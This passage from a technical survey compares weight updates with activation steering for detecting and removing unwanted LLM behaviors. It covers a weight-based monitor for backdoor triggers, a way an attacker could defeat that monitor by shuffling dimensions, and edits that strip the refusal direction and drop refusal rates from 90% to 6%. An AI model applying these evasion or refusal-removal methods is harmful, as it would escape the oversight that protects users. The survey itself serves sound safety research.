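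Suppose one direction's similarities have stayed between −0.05 and 0.12 in ordinary conversations, and then a prompt reaches 0.40. The monitor flags the prompt and widens the range to −0.05 to 0.40. A similar prompt that reaches 0.38 would then pass, so the detection rates below apply to the first time the monitor encounters a behavior.

The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary inputs. After n − 1 of them, the next ordinary input has a 1/n chance each of setting a new high or a new low on a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan skip the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model, so after 45,000 inputs the bound is about 5%. They measured rates below 1% for backdoored models, probably because an unusual input tends to set records on many directions at once.

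Most of the tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In these tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Other tests used models that developers had trained to forget a topic or stop producing certain content, and checked whether the monitor flagged prompts about that topic or content.

| What fine-tuning introduced | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary conversations |
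|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four models | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, fifth model | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained, averages for three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning, average of five models | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Suppressing harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

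The fifth LoRA model had three triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan think its detection rate was low because two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the ordinary conversations that set the ranges. When they retrained the model with rare trigger words, detection from the prompt alone rose from 27% to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words explain little of the shortfall. Detection also depends on how the backdoor was trained. In an earlier version of the experiment, poor training data left the fully fine-tuned models incoherent, and average detection was only 56% and 73% for two of the three trigger types.

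WeightWatch gets its directions from the weights, so it needs no examples of the behavior, and ordinary conversations are enough to set the ranges. Examples matter much more for activation methods. In one backdoored model, principal component analysis of the activations separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried an activation method that uses the same two models and no examples. It measures how far apart the models' activations are on each prompt and flags large distances. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught at least 96% of triggers in two of the reinforcement-learning models but only 12%, 20% and 52% in the other three. WeightWatch caught at least 98% in all five. Safety training had also changed the activations, and a single distance can't distinguish that change from the backdoor as measuring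 along separate directions can.

The method needs the original model to work reliably. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones, they caught every trigger in two of the five models but only 7% in another, which is no better than chance given a false positive rate of almost 10%. The subtraction also requires the two models' internal dimensions to be in the same order, so an attacker could defeat the monitor by shuffling them. However, this would make the weight difference suspiciously large.

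The same directions can also reveal behaviors that nobody named in advance. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public assistant models and had a language model describe the passages with the most extreme similarities to each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, but for only one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

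Many of the other descriptions were about punctuation or word fragments, and some directions mixed unrelated content, such as one in Llama that responded to both Chinese political essays and programming questions. A strong direction in an update is therefore worth checking for a behavior, but it may correspond to several behaviors or to none that a person would recognize.

### How much of an update is signal?

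In the worked example, the top direction held 99.6% of the squared size. Real updates are much more spread out. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the top direction held 4.2% on average. The difference between two random initializations of the same model, which is pure noise, held 0.6% in its top direction.

Whether such an update looks like noise depends on how its rank is measured. If we count the singular values that are at least 1% as large as the largest, the update has 97% of the maximum possible rank and noise has 99.6%, so the two look almost the same. Stable rank instead divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. It is 9.7% of the maximum rank for the update and 43.6% for noise, so the update looks far more concentrated.

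The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.2) shows how both can be right. Its two singular values pass the 1% cutoff, so the count is 2, but its stable rank is 9.04 / 9, or about 1.004. Real updates have a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones together hold most of the squared size.

Altaf also examined 13 pairs of released models. Every update had tens to hundreds of directions stronger than any in a random matrix of the same size, so WeightWatch's 20 directions per matrix are probably mostly among these. The weaker directions also contain some signal. Altaf removed the weakest directions from the post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B and tested the model on grade-school math problems. Removing 1.1% of the update's squared size had no measurable effect, but removing 59% lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. An unwanted behavior could therefore lie partly in the weaker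 directions.

A direction can stand out from noise without representing a behavior. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, training separately on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code produced updates with nearly the same stable rank. Wikipedia text with its words shuffled produced the most concentrated update, which Altaf cannot explain. Even the difference between two OLMo checkpoints that did not share a starting point had almost the same stable rank as a real fine-tuning update. The cosine similarity between the two checkpoints' weights was 0.00, so checking it would reveal that they were mismatched.

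Altaf's most relevant control for behaviors used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. For the control run, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, so there was no consistent preference to learn. The real and control updates had similar stable ranks, 0.053 and 0.055, but their directions differed a little. Two runs with real preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.084 with each other, compared with 0.040 and 0.001 with the control. In this test, what the model learned affected the direction of the update but hardly changed its stable rank.

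*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports that spectra can reveal what a model was trained to do. Using 38 LoRA adapters, Paul trained a classifier on the shape and directions of the updates. It perfectly separated adapters trained with DPO to prefer harmful answers from adapters trained the same way to prefer unhelpful ones, but the test for this comparison included only five adapters. The classifier also separated healthy adapters from harmful ones. However, the healthy ones came from supervised fine-tuning and most of the others from DPO, so it may have detected the training method instead of the harm.

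Paul then took a classifier trained on DPO adapters and tested it on adapters made without training, by inserting activation directions into LoRA matrices. It rated every one of these as less suspicious than every DPO adapter. The untrained adapters also stopped the model from writing coherent text, so they are a poor test of how the classifier would perform on a usable model. Still, a developer can't assume that a signature learned from one training method will work for another.

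Rounding can add directions that training did not produce. Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format, bf16, that keeps only eight significant binary digits. In OLMo 2 1B, the DPO and reinforcement learning stages each changed the weights by less than half a percent of their size. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% of those in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce. Someone searching the weaker directions for a behavior learned in reinforcement learning could be studying rounding error.

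Noise baselines also weaken an earlier claim about rank. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of W, another measure of how many directions a matrix uses. Altaf added random updates to Qwen3-0.6B that were as large as its real post-training update. The effective rank changed by only about 0.5%, but accuracy on the math problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. A small change in effective rank therefore doesn't show that post-training is superficial.

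### No spectrum before training

Before the first training step, ΔW is zero, so there is no spectrum to examine. To use these directions for prevention, a developer must take them from an earlier run or from the current run after it has started.

Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoor experiments suggest that the second option could come early enough. They fully fine-tuned nine models, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the backdoors became established at around step 250. At step 100, WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt in six of the models and 71–85% in the other three. But the test prompts contained the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would not know which of more than a thousand directions to block.

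If the developer has an earlier run, they can study the behavior it learned and then train again from the original weights. However, the second run may learn the same behavior partly through different directions, since Altaf found limited overlap between repeated runs.

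## When do a weight change and an activation change amount to the same thing?

A change to a model's weights can affect its answers only by changing its activations. For a single matrix W and an input h, the relationship is simple:

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

Changing a layer's weights by ΔW shifts its output by ΔWh, which depends on the layer's input h. Steering also shifts the output, but by the same vector for every input. Whether a developer can describe a weight change as steering, or the reverse, depends largely on how much this difference matters.

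### Constant and input-dependent shifts

Take the update ΔW = 0.5·uvᵀ, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). It adds half of the input's second number to the output's first number. This shifts the output by 1 along u for the input (1, 2), but doesn't change it for the input (1, 0). Steering with the vector (1, 0) would shift both outputs by 1 along u.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both kinds of shift into one formula. Some layers have a bias b, a learned vector that the layer adds to every output, so that it computes Wh + b. Changing both W and b shifts the output by

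ΔWh + Δb

A LoRA adapter changes only a layer's weight matrix, so what it adds to the layer's output depends on the input. Steering with a fixed vector adds the same vector for every input, which is exactly the same as changing the layer's bias.

Many current models, including Gemma and Llama, have no biases in these layers, so a developer who wants to make a steering vector permanent has to add a bias. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vector can't go into W instead. A matrix turns an input of zero into an output of zero, so no ΔW can produce the same nonzero shift for every input. It can come close if the layer's inputs all have a similar component in some direction. For example, if v·h is about 3 for every input h, then ΔW = (1/3)cvᵀ shifts every output by about c. The training-free task vectors of Perin and colleagues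 use a layer's average input in a similar way.

For a single input h, a weight update can reproduce any activation shift s. The update ΔW = shᵀ/(h·h) does this because ΔWh = s(hᵀh)/(h·h) = s. If h = (1, 2) and s = (1, 0), the rows of ΔW are (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0). This update adds (1, 0) to the layer's output for h, but only (0.2, 0) to its output for the input (1, 0).

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) replaced a prompt with updates of this form. They deleted the prompt and calculated rank-one changes to the MLP matrices, plus a change to a scaling vector, that gave the next token the activations it would have had with the prompt. Gemma 3 models then produced almost the same output probabilities as they had with the prompt. However, they had to calculate new updates for every token, so the method does not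 give a developer a single weight change that corresponds to a behavior.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for a single change that works for many tokens. If an instruction shifts the activation at token i by δᵢ, the constant vector with the smallest total squared error is the average of the δᵢ. This gives one justification for trait vectors, which are also differences between averages. In the example above, the shifts were 1 and 0, so the best constant is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on both inputs. The matrix 0.5·uvᵀ fits both exactly. Mazzawi and colleagues also use least squares to find the best matrix, which is built from a sum of rank-one updates, one per token.

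They applied the vector and the matrix together to Gemma 3 1B. When the changed model rewrote toxic comments without an instruction, it reduced toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original model with the instruction. However, its rewrites kept less of the meaning. It was also much worse at naming capital cities, getting 47.6% correct compared with 79.0% for the instructed model. One fixed change can therefore replace some instructions better than others.

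### How constant are the shifts from fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can shift activations differently for different inputs, but when the training data is narrow, the shift often varies little. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option in made-up scenarios. No example labeled the choice as risky, yet the model could afterwards identify itself as a risk taker. They trained a LoRA adapter on one layer's MLP and recorded the shift it produced at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of shifts had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1. The adapter was therefore adding nearly the same direction to both texts, though this measure ignores differences in sign and length.

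A single steering vector trained in place of the adapter did as well or better on every task except one involving a backdoor, where both methods failed the main test. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. Constant vectors gave nearly the same improvement as full fine-tuning for most models and datasets, and LoRA adapters usually closed the remaining gap.

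The vector that fine-tuning adds may differ from the trait vector a researcher would have extracted. In some of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a codename stood for a real city or a mathematical function. The obvious steering vector is the difference between the activations for the real name and those for the codename. The learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with it and also varied considerably across random seeds. Several different constant vectors can apparently produce the same behavior, so projecting out the obvious one might not prevent training from learning another.

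A constant shift can also cause a behavior that depends on the prompt. In the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues added the same trained vector to the last token of every prompt, but the model took risks only when the trigger was present. This held almost perfectly on new examples of the kind used in training. The vector passes through later attention layers, where its effect depends on the rest of the prompt. The backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the last token's original attention queries, which help determine how much it draws on each earlier token.

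Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested how much of an unwanted behavior a constant shift in activations can reproduce. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran 6,000 coding prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the differences in activations. Adding three times this average to the original model's activations made it give harmful answers in all 16 categories of two benchmarks. It gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model did, and those answers contained less irrelevant code.

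The constant part of the shift was therefore enough to make the model misbehave broadly, but the steered model did not behave exactly like the fine-tuned model. It complied with some requests that the fine-tuned model refused, which may be partly because the shift was tripled. The benchmarks also consist of harmful requests, so they measure whether a model is willing to comply, not whether it volunteers harmful advice when asked an ordinary question.

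### Embedding a projection in the weights

Unlike a constant vector, a projection fits into W exactly. Projecting a unit direction d out of a layer's output y = Wh leaves y − d(d·y), which is

Wh − ddᵀWh = (W − ddᵀW)h

so a developer can replace W with W − ddᵀW and run the model as usual. Take the toy matrix from the first section, with rows (2, 0) and (1, −1), and the sycophancy direction from the second, d = (0.8, 0.6). For the input (1, 3), the output is (2, −2), and its dot product with d is 0.4. Subtracting 0.4d leaves (1.68, −2.24). The edited matrix has rows (0.24, 0.48) and (−0.32, −0.64), and multiplying it by (1, 3) gives the same result.

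To keep d out of the whole residual stream, a developer has to edit every matrix that writes to it: the token embeddings and the last matrix of each attention component and MLP. Glass and colleagues did this for the refusal direction in each of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, though only partially in some of them. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They could also strengthen a direction by adding a multiple of ddᵀW instead of subtracting it. This amplifies whatever the model already writes along d, so it cannot introduce a behavior that was absent.

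Projection is one case of a more general rule. If an adapter changes a layer's output from y = Wx to y + Ay, where A is any matrix, the weight update ΔW = AW has the same effect. The reverse holds only for some updates, because a weight update can respond to differences between inputs that W discards, and an adapter that takes only y as input cannot. The last matrix of an MLP usually has many more inputs than outputs, so it discards many of these differences.

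### A small change to a whole layer

The equations so far cover one matrix at a time, while an MLP contains several matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared steering and fine-tuning in the gated MLP that most current models use:

GLU(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write m for the vector in the outer parentheses. Suppose a developer either adds a small Δh to the input or makes small changes to the three matrices. Ignoring products of small changes, the output changes by

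steering: W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

fine-tuning: (ΔW_d)m + W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The expressions in square brackets have the same form. Steering matches the updates to W_g and W_u if some Δh satisfies both W_g Δh ≈ ΔW_g h and W_u Δh ≈ ΔW_u h. The extra term, (ΔW_d)m, comes from the update to the last matrix, W_d, and has no counterpart in the steering formula.

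A toy MLP reads only the first number of its input, squares it if it is positive, and writes the result to the first number of its output. An input of 2 gives 4. Adding 0.1 to the input gives 4.41, and so does raising W_g and W_u by 5% each. But for an input of 4, the steered MLP gives 16.81 and the fine-tuned one gives 17.64, because the weight change now has the same effect as adding 0.2 to the input. If fine-tuning also changes W_d so that a tenth of the squared number goes to the second number of the output, steering the input cannot reproduce this, because the original W_d never writes there.

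In real models, W_d usually has more columns than rows and can write in every direction, so such a complete gap may be rare. In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper point out a more practical difficulty, which is that the match must hold for every token. The steering would have to vary from token to token to track all three updates at once.

The toy MLP also shows why the changes must be small. When the input rises by 0.1, the first-order formula predicts 4.4, close to the true 4.41. When the input rises by 2, the formula predicts 12, but the output is 16.

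Xu and colleagues varied the strength of interventions and tested the model on pairs of answers, one with a trait and one without it, for traits including psychopathy and power-seeking. They measured the log of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. For weight updates, LoRA adapters and steering vectors, this measure rose roughly linearly for small interventions and then flattened, while the model's ability to give a valid answer declined. The similar curves suggest that the methods have similar limits, but don't show that they change the same things inside the model.

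### Where the steering happens

Adding a vector after the MLP avoids the problem with W_d. A sufficiently flexible adapter there could reproduce any change that fine-tuning makes to the MLP's output. But the layer also passes on its input and the output of attention through the residual stream, along with the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output was 40–70% as large as the total in a Llama 3.2 model. They infer that steering after the MLP covers at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes, but this doesn't quite follow, because the size of an output doesn't determine how much fine-tuning changes it.

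They therefore place the adapter after the whole block, where the MLP's output has already been added to the residual stream. For a constant vector this makes no difference, because h′ + (MLP(h′) + v) equals (h′ + MLP(h′)) + v. The placement matters only for adapters whose output depends on the activations they read. An adapter after the MLP reads only the MLP's output, while one after the block reads the full stream. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, an adapter after the MLP receives zeros for every input and can add only a constant, but an adapter after the block can still respond to the input.

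The drawback of this flexibility is that an adapter may be unable to separate the MLP's output from the rest of the stream once the two have been added together. Adila and Cooper show that a linear adapter after the block can exactly copy one placed after the MLP if the two parts occupy separate sets of directions. Otherwise the copy may be only approximate.

### What each space can express alone

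Adila and colleagues make this limitation precise with a simplified layer that computes x + W₂F(x), where F is the nonlinear part of the MLP. They keep F fixed, fine-tune W₂, and steer after the block with a linear adapter S:

(I + S)(x + (W₂ + ΔW)F(x))

With fine-tuning alone, S is zero, so x always passes through unchanged. With steering alone, ΔW is zero, so the adapter has to apply the same transformation to x and W₂F(x). According to their proposition, using both allows almost any linear combination of x and F(x), which neither method can achieve alone.

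Their example has two output dimensions. Let x be a number on the first axis, let F(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the original layer output (x + F(x), 0). The available outputs are then:

- with fine-tuning, (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x))
- with steering, (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x)))
- with both, combinations such as (γ₁x + γ₂F(x), 0).

Suppose the task is to output the absolute value of x on the first axis, so 2 and −2 should both give 2. Fine-tuning alone can't do this, because F(x) is zero for x = −2 and the first output stays at −2 whatever α₁ is. Steering alone would need a different β₁ for each input, 0.5 for x = 2 and −1 for x = −2. The two methods succeed together if fine-tuning changes the sum to x − 2F(x), which is −2 for both inputs, and steering multiplies it by −1 to give 2.

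The proposition depends on F staying fixed. Full fine-tuning changes the matrices inside F, as well as attention and every other layer, so it can do more than the proposition allows. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that changing F could help, but not if F cannot represent x itself.

### Results on ordinary tasks

Adila and colleagues tested the approach on four models by training a low-rank adapter after every block and measuring accuracy on six reasoning and arithmetic benchmarks. Average accuracy was within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. The conference abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a larger gap, 0.4–1.5%.

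For three of the models, the table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points. ReFT is an earlier method that trains linear adapters on activations.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Constant vectors after each block | Linear adapters after each block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −4.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −3.4 | −0.9 |

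The methods in the last two columns act in the same place, so comparing them shows the effect of input dependence. Input-dependent adapters scored 2.4 to 4.0 points higher than constant vectors. The good results for post-block steering therefore apply to learned adapters and do not support trait vectors, which are constant and not trained on the task. The paper also reports that its adapters consistently outperform LoRA, but LoRA did better on Qwen3 4B.

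Adila and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter and an activation adapter together. At first this brought little benefit, because both learned nearly the same output directions. Early in training, both gradients depend on the same output error, so the adapters learn similar corrections. The researchers removed this overlap with an orthogonality constraint, replacing the activation adapter's output matrix W₂ with (I − VVᵀ)W₂, where VVᵀ projects onto the LoRA adapter's output directions.

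With this constraint, joint training gained up to 3.8 points. On the reading benchmark BoolQ, Llama 3.2 1B scored 88.5% with joint training, compared with 84.7% for a rank-8 LoRA adapter alone and 86.2% for an activation adapter alone. But joint training has more parameters than either. A rank-16 LoRA adapter, which is slightly larger than the joint setup, scored 88.4%. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, joint training beat the larger LoRA adapter five times, by at most 0.6 points, and lost three times, once by 5 points. These results are weak evidence that training in both spaces adds something that a larger weight update would not.

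None of these experiments measured sycophancy, misalignment or any other unwanted trait, and two models with equal accuracy can differ in other respects. Adila and Cooper also tried to copy a fine-tuned model more directly. They calculated the exact difference between its activations and the original model's at each layer. Adding these differences reproduces the fine-tuned model perfectly, but only by overwriting one model's activations with the other's. When they approximated the differences with the best linear function of the original activations, the resulting output probabilities were often further from the fine-tuned model's than ReFT's were. They then trained adapters on the tasks themselves, so the later results show that steering can learn a task about as well as fine-tuning, but not that it learns the same thing.

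### Equal outputs, different gradients

For prevention, a further difference matters. Two interventions that give a model the same outputs now can lead to different weights after more training.

The embedded projection is an example. Suppose one developer replaces the toy matrix W with W − ddᵀW before training, and another leaves W alone but projects d out of the output throughout training. For the input (1, 3), both start with the output (1.68, −2.24). The training step from the first section adds (0.1, 0.3) to the second row of the first developer's matrix. The output becomes (1.68, −1.24), whose dot product with d is 0.6, so the layer is already writing along d again. For the second developer, the projection removes the part of the gradient along d, and it would also remove anything the layer wrote along d.

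Real models can recover a behavior without restoring much of what an edit removed from their weights. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models on ordinary instruction data, of which about 0.1% was refusals. The average refusal rate rose from 6% to 61%, which undid 69% of the edit's effect. Yet on average, across all their experiments, training restored only 0.4% of what they had removed from the weights along d. Refusal had mostly returned by other means, so keeping the projection in place during training might not have prevented it. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning on different data, refusal hardly recovered.

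Steering and weight updates can also give earlier layers different gradients, even when they produce the same output. For the input (1, 2), adding the vector (1, 0) to the output has the same effect as adding the matrix with rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0) to W. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient g at the layer's output by the transpose of its weight matrix to get the gradient passed to earlier layers. If g = (1, 0), that gradient is (2, 0) with steering and (2.2, 0.4) with the weight change.

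Preventative steering adds a trait vector during fine-tuning, which is the same as adding a temporary bias. Keeping an evil vector as a permanent bias would make the model's answers more evil. The protection comes from how the weights change while the vector is present, which the equivalence does not predict. Grant and colleagues measured the gradient at the steered layer while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processed evil training answers. On average, training pushed the activations further toward evil without the evil vector and away from evil with it. A random vector of the same length did not reverse the push, and training with it still produced 98% of the evil score that undefended training did.

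## Can an unwanted behavior be separated from useful learning in either space?

Methods that project out a behavior assume that some set of directions carries the behavior and little else. Suppose useful training changes two weights by (2, 0), harmful training changes them by (0, 1), and training on both kinds of data changes them by (2, 1). Projecting out the harmful direction leaves (2, 0), the useful change. If harmful training instead changes the weights by (0.8, 0.6), the total is (2.8, 0.6), and projecting out the harmful direction leaves (0.72, −0.96). This removes most of the useful change to the first weight and shifts the second weight, which useful training would not have changed.

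Some existing defenses rely on this assumption. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SafeLoRA. It treats the weight difference between a model's unaligned base version and its aligned, post-trained version as a "safety subspace", and projects later updates onto it.

### Projecting useful and harmful updates

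In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update, and ranked the update's output directions using singular value decomposition. They then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on 20,000 math problems and on 4,000 harmful answers.

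If the columns of U are the top k directions of the alignment update, P = UUᵀ splits each fine-tuning update into two parts:

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW

In the first experiment, they added only PΔW to the aligned model. If the top directions were specific to safety, this should preserve much of what the model learned from harmful fine-tuning but little of what it learned from math. As controls, they used randomly chosen directions from the same decomposition and the top directions of a random matrix. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with half of the directions kept. A judge model scored harm from 1 to 5.

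| Part of the update kept | Math accuracy after math training | Harm score after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.74 |
| Random half (two controls) | 25% | 2.09–2.15 |
| Top half of the alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| All | 30% | 3.41 |

In all five models, the top half of the directions preserved more of both the math ability and the harmful behavior than either control did. Concentration of the updates in those directions does not explain this, because the projection kept a share of each update's squared size proportional to the number of directions, for useful and harmful updates and for top and random directions alike. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the top alignment directions has a large effect on behavior, good or bad.

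However, the top half's advantage over the controls was larger for harm than for math in four of the five models. In Llama 2 7B, the top half preserved 52% of the increase in harm, compared with 21–25% for the controls, and 60% of the gain in math, compared with 50%. The top directions could be slightly selective for harm, but harm was measured by a judge's score and math by accuracy, which are different scales, and the differences in accuracy are only a few points.

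### Trying to remove the harm from a mixed update

In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful answers into the math data and tried to remove the harm by keeping only (I − P)ΔW. They report that removing more directions reduced both harm and math accuracy. Removing the top alignment directions reduced harm about as much as removing random ones, but lowered accuracy more.

The paper's detailed scores are hard to match to this description. They rise toward the full fine-tune's scores as the fraction of directions grows, which suggests that the directions were kept rather than removed. If so, keeping the top half in Llama 2 7B preserved 50% of the math gain and 31% of the harm, while the random controls preserved 50–60% of the math gain and 26–31% of the harm. Shrinking the update reduced harm more than math in this model, but which directions were kept made little difference.

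The researchers also checked whether the projections damaged the models. In the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within about a point across all settings, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests. But multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's open-ended answers are coherent, and incoherent answers can affect harm scores. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it began answering harmful requests with single letters, and an automated judge rated many of these answers unsafe.

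Like any task vector, the alignment update contains everything its training changed, not just safety, so its main directions unsurprisingly matter for math. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with an update from fine-tuning base models only on safe answers to harmful questions. The results were similar, but this safety training was weak. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released aligned model scores 1.74. A stronger safety update might have given directions more specific to safety.

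They found no separation when they projected one layer at a time or when they used DPO for the safety training. But they always projected an update after training had finished, so the experiments don't show what a model would have learned with the projection in place from the start.

### Measuring overlap directly

Perhaps some other directions, outside the top ones in the alignment update, are specific to safety. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the useful, harmful and alignment updates in pairs. For each update they took the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of its squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain these directions for two updates, as perpendicular unit vectors, then

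mode subspace overlap = (sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random sets in d dimensions, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d.

The overlap between two updates should be compared with a random baseline. In three dimensions, suppose one update uses the first two axes and another uses only (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot products are 0.6 and 0, so the overlap is 0.36. This is less than the average overlap of 2/3 between two random sets of these sizes.

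All the real pairs overlapped more than they would by chance, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because both change safety. They change it in opposite directions, but the measure ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1. The useful and harmful updates might overlap most because both fine-tunes started from the same aligned model. But a shared starting point can't explain the result when the researchers used the safety-only update: its overlap with the useful update was the largest, and much larger than its overlap with the harmful one.

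Even if the main directions overlap heavily, a small part that doesn't overlap may still affect behavior, because the measure records only which directions are large.

The activation test has the same limitation. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model. They recorded the activation at the last generated token and measured how much the main directions of each set's activations overlapped. The math and harmful directions overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some models they overlapped more than the directions from the two harmful sets did with each other.

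But two sets of activations can share their main directions and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful prompts give (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones give (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first number accounts for 99% of the squared size in both sets, so the overlap is 1 at a threshold of 90%, even though the second number separates the sets perfectly. The test is therefore evidence against a large region of activation space specific to harmful prompts, but not against a single direction that distinguishes them from harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along such directions works in a given model, but they dispute the claim that the directions encode only safety and stay the same after more training.

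How well safe and unsafe behavior can be separated may also depend on the model. *DeepSight* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct represents the two in clearly distinct activation subspaces, while InternLM3-8B mixes them much more. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so separation might improve with size, but Qwen and InternLM are also different model families.

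### Evidence that safety can be orthogonal

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models to refuse about 4,000 harmful prompts, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from 18.3% to 0.45%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same data reduced the jailbreak success rate to 0.05%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 9.3%, probably in part because the model had begun refusing harmless questions.

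Their explanation is that an update won't interfere with what the model already knows if it reads from different input directions than the original weights do. To measure the overlap, they took the top eight input directions of the safety update and the top eight of the original weight matrix, and used the largest of the 64 dot products between them as a similarity score. For LoRA, the score was typically below 0.1 even in the matrices where it was highest, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

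A score below 0.1 is not unusual, because random directions in a large space are also nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such products is about 0.04. A random update would therefore also score below 0.1, and the paper reports no random baseline. The score of 0.4 for full fine-tuning is the unusual result.

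LoRA's design may account for some of the difference. An adapter computes BAh, so it can respond only to the input directions in the rows of A. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues note in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) that A starts as random numbers, so if training changes A only a little, the adapter keeps responding to nearly random directions regardless of the training data. But Mou and colleagues found higher similarity for adapters trained on finance and code than for the safety adapter, so the data have some influence.

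Comparing only the top eight directions also leaves out most of the original matrix. The argument for non-interference holds only if the update avoids every input direction that affects the matrix's output, but in a typical weight matrix nearly all directions do to some extent. A unit vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a dot product of only 0.016 with each, yet it lies entirely within the space they span.

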